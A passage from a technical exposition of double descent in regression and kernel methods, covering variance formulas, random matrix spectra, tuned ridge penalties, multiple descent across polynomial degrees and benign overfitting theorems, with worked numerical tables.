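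When p > n, the minimum-norm estimate is β̂ = XᵀK⁻¹y, with K = XXᵀ. Its noise part, XᵀK⁻¹ε, has squared length εᵀK⁻¹ε, which has expected value σ² times the trace of K⁻¹. The i-th diagonal entry of K⁻¹ is 1/h_i², where h_i is the distance from x_i to the span of the other training inputs. In the two-point example, h_i is sin 0.1, so each entry is about 100.

The other n − 1 inputs span n − 1 dimensions and leave p − n + 1 dimensions free. Hence h_i² is a sum of p − n + 1 squared standard normal variables, which is a chi-squared variable with that many degrees of freedom. The reciprocal of a chi-squared variable with k degrees of freedom has mean 1/(k − 2) if k > 2, and an infinite mean if k is 1 or 2. Adding up n such terms gives

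variance = σ²n/(p − n − 1) for p ≥ n + 2

Statisticians call the distribution of K⁻¹ inverse Wishart. Below the threshold the same argument applies to the p columns of X, each of which has n − p + 1 dimensions to itself, so

variance = σ²p/(n − p − 1) for p ≤ n − 2

Least squares has no bias below the threshold. Above it, the estimate from noiseless labels is the projection of β onto the span of the training inputs. That span is a random n-dimensional subspace of p-dimensional space, so by symmetry the projection keeps a fraction n/p of β's squared length r² on average. The squared bias is the remaining r²(1 − n/p).

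Belkin, Hsu and Xu (2020) proved these formulas for all n and p in *Two models of double descent for weak features*. Breiman and Freedman had derived the p ≤ n case in 1983. The next table evaluates the formulas for n = 200, σ² = 1 and r² = 5. Always predicting zero would have an excess risk of 5. The last column is |√n − √p|, which approximates the smallest nonzero singular value of X.

| p | Variance | Squared bias | Excess risk | Smallest singular value |
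|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 1.01 | 0 | 1.01 | 4.1 |
| 180 | 9.47 | 0 | 9.47 | 0.7 |
| 220 | 10.53 | 0.45 | 10.98 | 0.7 |
| 400 | 1.01 | 2.50 | 3.51 | 5.9 |
| 2000 | 0.11 | 4.50 | 4.61 | 30.6 |

The variance is also σ² times the sum of 1/s² over the nonzero singular values s of X, which explains the peak. A direction with s = 0.7 adds about 2σ², while one with s = 10 adds 0.01σ². With 180 or 220 features, a few directions have very small singular values, and the exact fit amplifies the noise along them. With 2,000 features, no singular value is much below 30, so the 200 directions together add only 0.11σ².

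The expected risk is infinite for p = n − 1, n and n + 1. The risk is finite for any single draw of the data, but the smallest singular value is close enough to zero, often enough, that the average over draws diverges.

This accounts for the large weights that Curth and colleagues measured near N = n. The variance divided by σ² is the average sum of squared weights at new inputs. It is large because only a small part of each training input is orthogonal to all the others. With n = 200 and p = 220, that part has an average squared length of 21, compared with 220 for the whole input.

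We can also use the model to test whether the norm explains the second descent. Above the threshold, the expected squared norm of the solution is r²n/p + σ²n/(p − n − 1). The second term is the variance, so the norm and the risk fall together just past the peak. Further out, between p = 400 and p = 2,000, the squared norm falls from 3.5 to 0.6 while the excess risk rises from 3.5 to 4.6. The norm keeps falling because the fit captures less of the signal, so a smaller norm does not by itself mean a better prediction.

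### The limit and the Marchenko–Pastur law

Hastie and colleagues let n and p grow together with the ratio γ = p/n fixed. The excess risk then converges to

σ²γ/(1 − γ) for γ < 1

r²(1 − 1/γ) + σ²/(γ − 1) for γ > 1

These limits are close to the exact values even for moderate n. At n = 200 and p = 220, the limiting variance is 10 and the exact variance is 10.5. The theorem also replaces the Gaussian assumption with a weaker one, that the entries of X are independent and identically distributed with mean zero, variance 1 and slightly more than four finite moments. The convergence holds for almost every sequence of training sets, so the formula describes single datasets as well as averages over many.

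The limits follow from the way the eigenvalues of XᵀX/n spread out. This matrix estimates the covariance of the inputs, which is the identity, so one might expect all its eigenvalues to be near 1. They are if n is much larger than p. When the two grow in proportion, the eigenvalues fill the interval from a = (1 − √γ)² to b = (1 + √γ)² with density

√((b − s)(s − a)) / (2πγs)

which is the Marchenko–Pastur law. For γ > 1, a share 1 − 1/γ of the eigenvalues is exactly zero as well, and the minimum-norm solution ignores those directions.

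For γ < 1 the variance is σ²γ times the average of 1/s under this law, and that average is 1/(1 − γ). At γ = 0.9 the eigenvalues run from 0.003 to 3.8. At γ = 1 the lower end reaches zero, and enough eigenvalues lie near zero that the average of 1/s diverges. Beyond γ = 1 the nonzero eigenvalues move away from zero again and the variance falls.

### When the second descent beats the first

In the table, the error at p = 2,000 is far below the peak but still more than four times the error at p = 100. For r² = 5σ², the limiting curve past the threshold is lowest at γ ≈ 1.81, where the excess risk is 3.47σ². It then rises towards 5σ², the excess risk of always predicting zero. Below the threshold, the excess risk goes to zero as γ does, so the second descent cannot reach the lowest risk on the curve. If the signal is no stronger than the noise (r² ≤ σ²), the minimum-norm fit is worse than predicting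 zero at every γ > 1.

The reason is that the true function in this model always uses exactly the p features that the learner has, while its total strength r² stays fixed. Moving right along the curve therefore replaces the problem with a harder one, in which the same signal is spread over more unknown coefficients. This differs from adding features to a model of one dataset, where the smaller model was missing those features.

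Belkin, Hsu and Xu analysed that case. The true function uses D features, and the learner gets a random p of them. The signal carried by the missing features is independent of the ones the learner has, so it acts as additional noise. Each new feature then has two effects, since it brings in signal and also removes noise. With n = 40, D = 100, ‖β‖² = 1 and σ² = 0.04, their formula gives these test errors, which include the noise in the new label:

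| Features used | 0 | 20 | 38 | 50 | 70 | 100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Test error | 1.04 | 1.72 | 25.7 | 3.04 | 1.11 | 0.67 |

Using all D features is the best choice here, as it is whenever D > n + 1 and ‖β‖²/σ² exceeds D/(D − n − 1), which is about 1.7 in this example. The example has no first descent, because using a few random features gives a higher test error than using none.

The result depends on choosing the features at random. If the squared coefficients instead fall off as 1/j² and the learner adds the most useful features first, the same formula gives the lowest test error, about 0.12, at 14 features. Using all 100 features still gives 0.67. Belkin, Hsu and Xu call choosing the most useful features first "prescient" selection, and associate it with scientific work in which researchers pick variables because they understand them. Image and speech recognition, which have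 many individually weak features, are closer to the random case.

Hastie and colleagues studied a model that lies between the two, in which the share of the signal still missing shrinks as (1 + γ)^(−a) when features are added. If r² > σ² and a is small enough, the lowest risk is past the threshold. This minimum may be only slightly below the excess risk of always predicting zero. For a = 1 and r² = 5σ², it is about 4.62σ² at γ ≈ 5.3, which is 8% lower.

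Extra features help more clearly in the latent-space model of Hastie and colleagues, where the label depends on d hidden variables and every observed feature is a noisy measurement of some combination of them. However many features there are, they contain no more signal than d perfect measurements would, but the measurement errors average out as features are added. In the cases they computed, with 20 times as many training examples as hidden variables, risk keeps falling as γ increases from the threshold to infinity.

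The noise in the features also helps by acting as an implicit ridge penalty, as the two-point example shows. With many features, the noise vectors of different training examples are nearly orthogonal and have nearly equal lengths, so they add roughly a multiple of the identity to the kernel matrix K. Hastie and colleagues find that for large γ the best explicit penalty in this model tends to zero, even when the labels are noisy. In the isotropic model, the implicit penalty is too strong when p is much larger than n, because the whole of K is then close to p times the identity and the fit shrinks the signal along with the noise.

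### Random nonlinear features

None of these models quite matches the random-feature experiments on images, where a nonlinear function turns each input into N features. Mei and Montanari (2019), in *The generalization error of random features regression*, calculated the test error for a model with features of this kind. Inputs are uniformly distributed on a sphere in d dimensions, each feature applies a fixed nonlinear function to the inner product of the input with a random vector, and ridge regression fits the coefficients. N, d and the number of examples n go to infinity with N/d and n/d fixed.

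All three have to grow together because each limits the fit in a different way. If N went to infinity first, the model would be an exact kernel method with no visible threshold at N = n, and if n did, the model would always be below the threshold. When n is only proportional to d, there are too few examples to learn more than the linear part of the target function, so the rest behaves like label noise.

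Each feature similarly splits into a constant, a part that is linear in the input, and a remainder uncorrelated with both. Hastie and colleagues point out that replacing the remainder with independent noise turns this model into their latent-space model, with the d input coordinates as the hidden variables. Each added random feature is then another noisy measurement of the same input.

As the ridge penalty tends to zero, the test error diverges at N = n, as do both its variance and its bias. In the isotropic Gaussian model, by contrast, the bias stays finite at the threshold. Here "bias" means the error that remains after averaging over label noise alone, with the inputs and random features held fixed. It includes the part of the target that the features cannot represent, which small singular values amplify just as they amplify noise. A peak can therefore appear even when the labels are noiseless.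 This may be why CIFAR-100 networks showed a peak without added label noise, although these calculations do not cover trained networks.

When the penalty is tuned separately for each N, the peak disappears and the error is lowest in the limit N/d → ∞. The best penalty in that limit depends on the signal-to-noise ratio. Above a critical ratio, the best penalty is vanishingly small, so the minimum-norm interpolant with infinitely many features is the best model in the family. Below that ratio, a positive penalty does better. An unpenalised fit cannot always be best at N → ∞, because if the labels were pure noise, the best number of features would be zero.

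Mei and Montanari take N, n and d to infinity with a positive penalty and only then let the penalty shrink. Strictly speaking, their theorem therefore describes ridge regression with a very small penalty on a very large problem.

### A tuned ridge penalty removes the peak

If small singular values cause the peak, a penalty that limits their effect should remove it. In the isotropic Gaussian model the proof takes a few lines. Ridge regression with penalty λ has expected excess risk

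E Σ (r²λ²/p + σ²s_i²) / (s_i² + λ)²

where the sum runs over all p directions in feature space and s_i = 0 for those that the training inputs do not reach. The first term in the numerator is the cost of shrinking the signal, and the second is the cost of fitting noise. Differentiating a single term of the sum shows that it is smallest at λ = pσ²/r². The singular value has dropped out, so one penalty is best for every direction at once, and each term becomes

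σ² / (s_i² + pσ²/r²)

Small singular values are now harmless, because no term can exceed r²/p, the amount of signal in its direction. Adding a training example adds a row to X, which can raise singular values but never lower them, so no term can increase. *Optimal Regularization Can Mitigate Double Descent* (Nakkiran, Venkat and colleagues, 2020) uses this argument to prove that with the best penalty, more data never raises the expected test error. The theorem holds for every finite n and p and every β. More data also never raises this error when the penalty is larger than the best one.

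In the limit of large n and p, the tuned excess risk at the ratios in the first table is 0.74, 1.59, 1.98, 3.11 and 4.59 (for p = 100, 180, 220, 400 and 2,000). The penalty removes more than four fifths of the excess risk at p = 220, but only reduces it from 4.61 to 4.59 at p = 2,000. The tuned risk rises with p throughout, so in this model the second descent disappears along with the peak. Without the penalty, the risk falls beyond the peak because omitting the penalty does less harm as features are added.

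Nakkiran, Venkat and colleagues proved the matching result for a model that grows while the dataset stays fixed. The model is fitted to a random projection of the inputs onto fewer dimensions. With the best penalty, a larger projection is never worse, so there is again no peak.

By contrast, in Hastie and colleagues' model, where the share of missing signal shrinks as features are added, tuned ridge regression does best near γ = 1, exactly where the unpenalised fit is worst, and then gets worse with more features. The results probably differ because random projections spread the signal evenly across features. In Hastie and colleagues' model, later features carry less signal, but the penalty treats every coefficient alike.

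The best penalty depends on r² and σ², which are unknown in practice. Hastie and colleagues show that, for isotropic features, a penalty chosen by leave-one-out cross-validation performs as well asymptotically as the best one. Nakkiran, Venkat and colleagues tested a range of penalties on real images. With random ReLU features on Fashion-MNIST, the best penalty removed the peak, whether they varied the number of examples or the number of features. For five-layer convolutional networks on CIFAR-100, the test error under the best penalty for each width was "largely monotonic", and that penalty differed between widths.

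Tuning the ridge penalty does not always prevent test error from rising with more data. Nakkiran, Venkat and colleagues constructed a small counterexample in which the input takes only two values. With probability 0.98 it is (1, 0) and the label is 1. Otherwise it is (0, 1) and the label is +20 or −20 at random. Going from one training example to two raises the test error of optimally tuned ridge regression from below 8.157 to above 8.179. Ridge regression applies the same λ to both coordinates, although the noisy one needs a heavy penalty and the clean one almost none. The counterexample violates the theorem's assumptions because its inputs are far from Gaussian and its noise depends on the input.

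### Relaxing the assumptions

The first calculations assumed independent Gaussian features with equal variance, a linear target function, and noise that does not depend on the input. Later work has relaxed most of these assumptions.

Correlated features are the best understood case. Below the threshold, the limiting risk σ²γ/(1 − γ) is the same for every well-behaved covariance matrix. Above it, the risk depends on the covariance eigenvalues and on how β aligns with the eigenvectors, and Hastie and colleagues give formulas for both bias and variance. The formulas have error bounds for finite n, but these require p/n to stay a fixed distance from 1, so they apply to the sides of the peak but not its top.

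Results for independent features can also hold for dependent ones. Hastie and colleagues generated p features by applying a "purely nonlinear" function, such as a shifted absolute value, to random combinations of d Gaussian inputs. When p is much larger than d, these features contain far less randomness than p independent numbers, but the limiting bias and variance are the same as for independent features, provided that the coefficients β are random with no preferred direction. Liao and colleagues (2020), in *A Random Matrix Analysis of Random Fourier Features*, derived the double-descent curve for random Fourier features, the kind that Belkin and colleagues used on MNIST, without strong assumptions on the data distribution. Their predictions match measurements on real datasets, which makes this work the closest link between the theory and the image experiments.

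Xu, Shen and Zhao (2026), in *Double Descent for Random Fourier Series Models*, study a matrix with no Gaussian entries. They start from the D by D discrete Fourier transform matrix, whose entries are values of fixed waves, and keep random subsets of about n rows and p columns. Belkin, Hsu and Xu had solved this model for noiseless labels and p > n, and the new paper adds noise and the case p < n. The excess risk again contains a sum of reciprocals of squared singular values, and in the limit it is infinite at p = n.

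Their formulas also show when overparameterisation gives the lower risk. Let the signal have total strength 1 and the noise total strength σ². Using all D columns gives an excess risk of 1 − (1 − σ²)n/D, which is below the lowest risk attainable for p < n exactly when σ² < 1, whatever the value of n/D. In the Gaussian model, the signal has to be more than D/(D − n − 1) times as strong as the noise. The condition is weaker in the Fourier model because the rows of the full transform are orthogonal, so with all the columns in use every singular value is 1 and the fit does not amplify the noise.

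*Shaping double descent in quantum extreme learning through model design* (2026) first proves the Gaussian case, then drops the assumption that the features are independent and identically distributed, which features computed by a quantum circuit would not satisfy. *Deep Learning Theory through the Lens of Statistical Physics* (2026) still describes a complete theory for models in general as elusive. The rigorous results it lists concern linear regression, random features and kernel methods.

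Unequal variances can also change the number of peaks. Nakkiran, Venkat and colleagues simulated regression with 30 Gaussian inputs, 15 with variance 10 and 15 with variance 1, and put nearly all of the signal in the low-variance inputs. As they added training examples, the error of the unpenalised fit peaked near n = 15 and again at n = 30. The first peak occurs where the number of examples matches the number of high-variance inputs. The low-variance inputs give each example a component that the other examples don't share, but it is too small to suppress the peak, and their signal acts as noise when fitting the high-variance inputs. Tuning the ridge penalty separately for each sample size removed both peaks.

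## Where the peaks fall for nonlinear kernels

In the simulation with 30 inputs, the error peaked twice because half of the inputs were strong and half were weak. A nonlinear kernel creates such groups even from inputs with equal variances. For example, the features of the kernel K(x, x′) = t + 0.01t², where t = x·x′/d, are the d coordinates of the input and, much more weakly, the products of two coordinates. The exponential kernel K(x, x′) = e^t has products of every degree. As the number of training examples n grows, it passes the number of features in one group after another, and the test error can peak each time. Whether it peaks depends largely on how strong the remaining groups are.

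### The kernel matrix when n and d are comparable

El Karoui (2010), in *The spectrum of kernel random matrices*, worked out what the kernel matrix looks like when n and d grow in proportion. Let the kernel have the form K(x, x′) = h(x·x′/d) with h smooth, and let the inputs have d independent coordinates with mean 0 and variance 1. For a single input, x·x/d is then close to 1. For two different inputs, x·x′/d is close to 0, with a typical size of 1/√d. We can therefore expand every off-diagonal entry of the kernel matrix around zero:

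h(t) = h(0) + h′(0)t + ½h″(0)t² + …

The constant h(0) is the same in every entry, and h′(0)t gives a multiple of the linear kernel matrix XXᵀ/d. The entries of the quadratic term are only about 1/d in size, but a matrix with 1/d in all n² places has an eigenvalue of n/d, which does not vanish. El Karoui proved that only the average of t², which is 1/d, matters in the limit. It adds h″(0)/(2d) to the constant. The fluctuations around that average and the higher terms contribute nothing.

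On the diagonal t is close to 1, so an expansion around zero fails. The true entries are about h(1), while the constant and linear terms supply only h(0) + h′(0). The shortfall is the same for every training example, so correcting it takes a multiple of the identity matrix. With J for the matrix of ones, the result is

K ≈ (h(0) + h″(0)/(2d)) J + h′(0) XXᵀ/d + bI, where b = h(1) − h(0) − h′(0)

The approximation holds in operator norm, so the largest error in any eigenvalue of K tends to zero. If the inputs have covariance matrix Σ, their average variance τ = tr(Σ)/d replaces 1, and b becomes h(τ) − h(0) − h′(0)τ.

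### Curvature as a built-in ridge

The number b is the height of h at t = 1 above its tangent line at t = 0. It is zero for the linear kernel and e − 2, or about 0.72, for e^t. When h is a power series with nonnegative coefficients, b is the sum of the coefficients of degree two and higher. The terms of these degrees give each training input a component that it barely shares with any other input, like the private coordinates in the two-point example. The interpolant therefore fits every training label but predicts on new inputs almost exactly as ridge regression on the linear features would.

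With n = d = 200, the smallest eigenvalue of XXᵀ/d is almost always below 0.0001, while that of the e^t kernel matrix is about 0.72. To see what this does to the test error, let λ_j be the eigenvalues of XXᵀ/d and let ρ = b/h′(0) be the built-in ridge relative to the strength of the linear part. Label noise then adds

(σ²/d) Σ λ_j/(λ_j + ρ)²

to the test error. The Marchenko–Pastur law gives the limit of this sum, shown here in multiples of σ² for three choices of h:

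| n/d | t (ρ = 0) | t + 0.01t² (ρ = 0.01) | e^t (ρ = 0.72) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 1.00 | 0.93 | 0.15 |
| 1 | infinite | 4.5 | 0.24 |
| 1.5 | 2.00 | 1.79 | 0.27 |
| 2 | 1.00 | 0.96 | 0.27 |
| 3 | 0.50 | 0.49 | 0.24 |

The exponential kernel has only a low, wide hump that peaks near n = 1.7d. A little curvature makes the peak finite but leaves it visible. When the curvature ρ is small, the peak's height is roughly σ²/(2√ρ), so quadrupling the curvature roughly halves it.

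The built-in ridge also shrinks the signal. At n = d, the e^t kernel leaves about 39% of the strength of a linear target unlearned, whereas the linear kernel would learn all of it from noiseless labels. The choice of kernel sets this ridge, so it is not tuned to the noise.

El Karoui proved a similar result for kernels that depend on the distance between inputs. For the Gaussian kernel exp(−‖x − x′‖²/d) and the same independent coordinates, b is 1 − 3e⁻², or about 0.59, and the linear part has strength 0.27. The approximation also contains terms that depend on the lengths of the inputs, but their combined rank is at most three. Here ρ is about 2.2 and noise adds only about 0.07σ² at n = d, so a Gaussian kernel of this width should have no sharp peak there.

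If the bandwidth is too small, a kernel matrix can be well conditioned and still give a useless predictor. El Karoui also considered the Gaussian kernel without the division by d. In 100 dimensions, two random inputs are a squared distance of about 200 apart, so their similarity under this kernel is about e⁻²⁰⁰. The kernel matrix is then practically the identity, with a condition number of about 1, and the interpolant predicts practically zero at every new input.

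All of this relies on random inputs being nearly orthogonal and nearly equal in length. El Karoui warned that real datasets may not have this geometry.

### A guarantee for interpolation

Because the approximation is linear, many readers took El Karoui's result to mean that kernels do not help in high dimensions. Liang and Rakhlin (2018), in *Just Interpolate*, used it to explain why exact fitting can work. They assume that n and d are proportional and that the inputs are a linear transformation of independent coordinates with slightly more than eight finite moments. No eigenvalue of the covariance matrix may exceed 1. The true function f* must lie in the kernel's function space, and h must be nonlinear and smooth near zero, with K(x, x) never above some constant M. For centred data, the excess risk of the minimum-norm interpolant is then, with high probability, at most V + B plus a remainder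 that vanishes as n and d grow:

V = (8σ²/d) Σ λ_j/(λ_j + ρ)²

B = ‖f*‖² · min over k of [ (1/n) Σ_{j>k} λ_j(K) + 2M√(k/n) ]

Here λ_j(K) is the j-th largest eigenvalue of the kernel matrix. V bounds the variance and is eight times the noise formula above. B bounds the squared bias and is small when a few eigenvalues make up nearly all of the trace of K. Given guesses for σ² and ‖f*‖, anyone can calculate both terms from the training inputs.

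Curvature affects the two terms in opposite ways. A larger ρ lowers V, but every eigenvalue of K is at least about b, so B cannot fall much below b‖f*‖². For the bound to approach zero, b has to shrink while V stays small, and for a fixed h that means the average variance τ must be small. In one of Liang and Rakhlin's examples, a fraction ε of the input directions has variance 1 and the rest have variance 0. Then ρ is about ε², V is of order εd/n and B is of order ε, so with n > d both terms go to zero as ε does.

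They also computed the two terms, up to constants, for d = 100, n = 500 and a family of covariance matrices. As the eigenvalue decay became slower, ρ rose from 0.005 to 0.75, V fell from 14.3 to 0.19, and B rose from 0.08 to 1.6. In simulations, the actual test error was also lowest at an intermediate rate of decay. When the inputs have equal variance in every direction, the guarantee fails, and interpolation fails too because the variance itself does not go to zero, as the last column of the table above also shows.

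Liang and Rakhlin tested exact fitting on all 45 pairs of MNIST digits, with one digit labelled 1 and the other −1. They fitted about 10,000 images per pair with the Gaussian kernel exp(−‖x − x′‖²/784), either exactly or with a ridge penalty of 0.1 or 1. The exact fit had the lowest squared error for every pair. For 0 against 1, the errors were 0.5%, 1.0% and 1.7% of the variance of the labels, respectively, and for 4 against 9, the hardest pair, they were 10.2%, 11.6% and 18.1%. On a finer grid of penalties, the exact fit had the lowest error for all pairs but one. The eigenvalues of both the kernel matrix and the covariance matrix of the images decayed quickly, as the theory requires.

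The smallest positive penalty on that grid was 0.01, so a much smaller one might have done better than none. Nearly all MNIST labels are correct, so the experiment shows that adding to the built-in penalty does harm when there is little noise, but it gives little evidence about fitting noisy labels.

### A new threshold for each degree

The features of degree two and higher act like a multiple of the identity only while they far outnumber the training examples. In d dimensions there are (d + k − 1)!/(k!(d − 1)!) different products of k coordinates, or about d^k/k! when d is large. For d = 20, there are 20 features of degree one, 210 of degree two and 1,540 of degree three.

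With 20 examples, the linear features are at their threshold, and the quadratic and higher features act as a ridge. With about 210 examples, the kernel has already learned the linear part, the quadratic features are at their threshold, and only the cubic and higher features still act as a ridge. Near 1,540 examples, the cubic features reach their threshold, and only the quartic and higher features act as a ridge.

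Liang, Rakhlin and Zhai (2019), in *On the Multiple Descent of Minimum-Norm Interpolants*, proved a bound with this pattern. They let d grow as n^α for some α between 0 and 1 and assumed independent input coordinates. If n lies between d^k and d^(k+1), and is larger than d^k by at least a logarithmic factor, label noise adds at most a constant times

d^k/n + n/d^(k+1)

to the test error. Both terms have counterparts in the linear model, where the variance is about σ²p/n when n is much larger than p and about σ²n/p when p is much larger than n. Here d^k/n is the cost of estimating the features up to degree k, and n/d^(k+1) is the cost of fitting the remaining noise with features of the next degree.

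The proof bounds the sum of squared weights in K⁻¹k(x), where k(x) lists the new input's similarities to the training inputs. The degree-i part of k(x) has a squared length of about n/d^i. The hard part is proving that, for every degree i up to k, the kernel matrix has eigenvalues of at least about n/d^i in the corresponding directions. Degree i then contributes at most about (n/d^i)/(n/d^i)² = d^i/n, which is largest for i = k. For degrees above k, we know only that the eigenvalues of K stay above a positive constant, so those degrees contribute at most a multiple of n/d^(k+1).

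The bound is lowest at n = d^(k+1/2), where it is of order 1/√d. At n = d^k it is a constant, so it gives no useful guarantee. The bound rises and falls repeatedly as n passes successive powers of d. A similar bound holds for the squared bias if f* is somewhat smoother than functions in the kernel's space have to be. In terms of n, the bound at its low points is of order n^(−1/(2k+1)), which shrinks more slowly for larger k. This is consistent with the finding that, for some kernels, predictors that fit noisy data exactly do not converge at all when d stays fixed.

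A rising upper bound does not prove that the error rises, so Liang and colleagues measured the variance of the interpolant with n = 5,000 and many values of d. They found peaks where the theory predicts them, but left a matching lower bound as an open problem. They also showed that for a polynomial kernel of degree k, the variance is at most of order d^k/n once n is well above d^k, so there are no further peaks.

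### Exact learning curves

Two papers from 2022 replaced the bound with exact limits for the error when inputs are uniform on a sphere. In *Sharp Asymptotics of Kernel Ridge Regression Beyond the Linear Regime*, Hu and Lu (2022) let n grow in proportion to d^k/k! and used noisy labels from a target that varies along only one direction of the input. In the limit, the fit fully recovers every part of the target below degree k. The parts of the target above degree k act as additional label noise, and the parts of the kernel above degree k act as an additional ridge penalty.

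Let ρ_k be the total ridge, explicit and built-in, divided by the kernel's strength at degree k. At n = d^k/k!, their formula multiplies the noise, including the unlearned part of the target, by

½ [ (ρ_k + 2)/√(ρ_k² + 4ρ_k) − 1 ]

For k = 1 and no explicit penalty, this is the n = d row of the earlier table. Hu and Lu illustrated their result with the kernel 1 + t + t²/2 + t³/30 and an explicit penalty of 0.0001, for which the formula gives these values:

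| Degree k | Threshold | Strength at degree k | Total ridge | Noise multiplied by |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | d | 1 | 0.53 | 0.31 |
| 2 | d²/2 | 0.5 | 0.033 | 1.5 |
| 3 | d³/6 | 0.033 | 0.0001 | 8.6 |

Their learning curve has no peak at the first threshold, a slight one at the second and a sharp one at the third, where the kernel has no higher degrees left. Without the explicit penalty, the third peak would be infinite, as in the linear model. The peaks depend just as much on the amount of noise. If the labels are exact and the target has no part above degree k, there is nothing to amplify at the degree-k threshold, so no peak appears there, however weak the ridge.

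Xiao, Hu and colleagues (2022) proved in *Precise Learning Curves and Higher-Order Scaling Limits for Dot Product Kernel Regression* that the eigenvalues for the features of each degree follow the Marchenko–Pastur law when n is proportional to the number of those features. The peaks at higher degrees therefore have the same cause as the peak in linear regression. Their theorem averages over random targets, but their simulations matched it for individual targets too.

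They also varied how quickly the kernel weakens from one degree to the next, using kernels that correspond to a convolutional network with one hidden layer. When each degree is 2, 8, 32 or 128 times weaker than the one before, the formula multiplies the noise by about 0.17, 0.9, 2.3 or 5.2, respectively. The measured error fell steadily for factors of 2 and 8 and had several peaks for 32 and 128. The labels in these simulations contained no noise, so the peaks came entirely from parts of the target too complex to learn from n examples.

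In low dimensions the peaks fall somewhat later than d^k/k!, because the examples have to cover the lower degrees as well. Xiao and colleagues got a better fit by counting all features up to degree k. On a sphere in 20 dimensions this puts the peaks near 20, 229 and 1,749. (The squares of the coordinates add up to a constant there, which makes some of the products redundant.)

### Beyond the sphere

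Features of real data do not fall into neat groups by degree. Misiakiewicz and Saeed (2024), in *A non-asymptotic theory of Kernel Ridge Regression*, studied a formula that needs no such groups and applies at finite n. Other researchers had already found that it matched experiments, but had proved it only under restrictive assumptions. The formula uses the eigenvalues ξ_1 ≥ ξ_2 ≥ … of the kernel over the whole input distribution, together with the target's coefficients β_j on the matching eigenfunctions. For an exact fit, choose κ so that the shares a_j = ξ_j/(ξ_j + κ) add up to n. The test error is then approximately

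(σ² + Σ (1 − a_j)²β_j²) / ((1/n) Σ a_j(1 − a_j))

Each a_j is the share of component j that the fit learns. The numerator contains the noise and the unlearned signal, and the denominator determines how much the fit amplifies them. The denominator is close to zero only if nearly every share is close to 0 or 1, so a sharp peak requires a steep drop in the eigenvalues just after the n-th. If the eigenvalues fall off smoothly, for example as 1/j², many components are always partly learned, so the denominator stays near ½ for all large n and there is no peak.

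Misiakiewicz and Saeed proved explicit error bounds for this approximation under general conditions on the kernel's eigenfunctions, and checked those conditions for inner-product kernels on the sphere. They tested the formula on MNIST with two Gaussian kernels and one kernel derived from a deep network. They estimated the eigenvalues and coefficients from 25,000 images and fitted up to 20,000 images exactly. The predictions agreed closely with the measured errors. The proof does not cover these images, so the agreement is evidence that the formula holds more widely.

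More recent work applies the same approach to quantum kernels, which compare inputs using the quantum states that a circuit prepares from them. A circuit with q qubits gives at most 4^q independent features, or 64 for three qubits and 1,024 for five. Once n reaches the number of features, no weaker features remain to act as a ridge. Kamisoyama and colleagues derived a formula for the test error of quantum kernels with an explicit ridge penalty and showed how the penalty lowers the peak. The formula becomes exact only as the numbers of features and examples grow, but it matched simulations with three and five qubits.

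The review *Deep Learning Theory through the Lens of Statistical Physics* describes the interpolation threshold as a critical point with diverging variance. That is accurate for an unpenalised kernel with finitely many features, such as a quantum or polynomial kernel, but for kernels like e^t, which have features of every degree, the variance stays finite at every threshold.

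## Theorems on when fitting noise does little harm

Even where the variance stays finite at every threshold, it can be large, and more data may not reduce it. A method is consistent if its excess risk over the best possible predictor goes to zero as the number of training examples n grows. Kernel ridge regression with a well-chosen penalty is consistent for all the common kernels. Minimum-norm interpolants of noisy labels can also be consistent when the number of input dimensions d grows with n, but most theorems for fixed d show that they are not.

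### A smooth part plus narrow spikes

A consistent interpolant must be close to the true function f* at almost every new input, yet pass through every noisy training label. Its graph therefore looks like a smooth curve with a thin spike at each training example.

Haas, Holzmüller and colleagues (2023), in *Mind the spikes*, build such functions by adding two kernels:

K(x, x′) = K̃(x, x′) + ρS(x, x′)

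Here K̃ is a smooth kernel and S is a very narrow bump of height 1. If the bump is much narrower than the gaps between training inputs, S(x_i, x_j) is 1 for i = j and almost 0 otherwise. The kernel matrix is then the smooth kernel's matrix plus ρI. The interpolant's coefficients c_i are therefore those of ridge regression with the smooth kernel and penalty ρ, and the interpolant is

f̂(x) = Σ c_i K̃(x, x_i) + ρ Σ c_i S(x, x_i)

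The first sum is the ridge regression prediction. At a training input x_i, the second sum equals ρc_i, the amount by which ridge regression misses the label y_i. Away from the training inputs, it is almost zero. The private coordinates in the earlier two-point example also fit the remaining error at the training inputs while barely changing predictions elsewhere, as does the built-in ridge of a curved kernel in high dimensions.

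### Effective ranks and the cost of noise

Bartlett, Long and colleagues (2019), in *Benign Overfitting in Linear Regression*, worked out which linear problems allow this. Let λ_1 ≥ λ_2 ≥ … be the eigenvalues of the features' covariance matrix, so that λ_i is the variance of the features along the i-th direction. (For a kernel, these are its eigenvalues over the input distribution.) Split the directions at some index k. The first k directions do the predicting, and the rest, the tail, have to absorb the noise. Two effective ranks measure how many directions the tail has for this purpose:

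r_k = Σ_{i>k} λ_i / λ_{k+1}

R_k = (Σ_{i>k} λ_i)² / Σ_{i>k} λ_i²

If the tail consists of m equal eigenvalues, both ranks are m. If a few eigenvalues dominate it, both are small. The split index k* is the smallest k for which r_k ≥ bn, where b is a constant greater than 1. When k* is less than a certain fraction of n, the expected excess risk due to noise is

σ²(k*/n + n/R_{k*})

up to constant factors, and the bound holds in both directions. When k* is larger than that, or no such k exists, the excess risk is at least a constant multiple of σ².

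The first term is the usual error in estimating k* coefficients from n examples. The second term comes from the tail. Once r_k ≥ bn, the eigenvalues of the tail's contribution to the kernel matrix are all equal up to a constant factor, so the tail acts like a ridge penalty of size T = Σ_{i>k} λ_i. When the interpolant fits a noise vector ε, its tail coefficients are about X_tailᵀε/T. The squared coefficient in direction i is about nσ²λ_i/T², and a new input has variance λ_i in that direction. Multiplying the two and summing over the tail gives σ²n Σλ_i²/T², which is σ²n/R_k.

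Suppose that n = 100, one direction has variance 1, and 10,000 others have variance 0.001 each. Then r_0 is only 11, while r_1 and R_1 are both 10,000, so k* = 1. Both terms, 1/100 and 100/10,000, equal 0.01, so fitting 100 noisy labels exactly adds only about 2% of the noise variance to the test error.

The tail also shrinks the signal. Its total variance of 10 acts as a penalty against a strength of about 100 in the large direction, which lowers the fitted coefficient by about 9%. If the small variances were 0.01, the penalty would be 100 and the coefficient would fall by half. The theorem therefore has a separate signal term that vanishes if r_0/n goes to zero.

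When the small variances are 0.0001, the coefficient falls by only 1% and the error from noise barely changes, but the condition number of the kernel matrix rises from about 14 to about 125. The extra ill-conditioning comes from the large direction, for which there is plenty of data. The tail's part of the matrix, which determines how much noise affects predictions through the spikes, has a condition number of about 1.5 in both cases.

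### Which spectra pass

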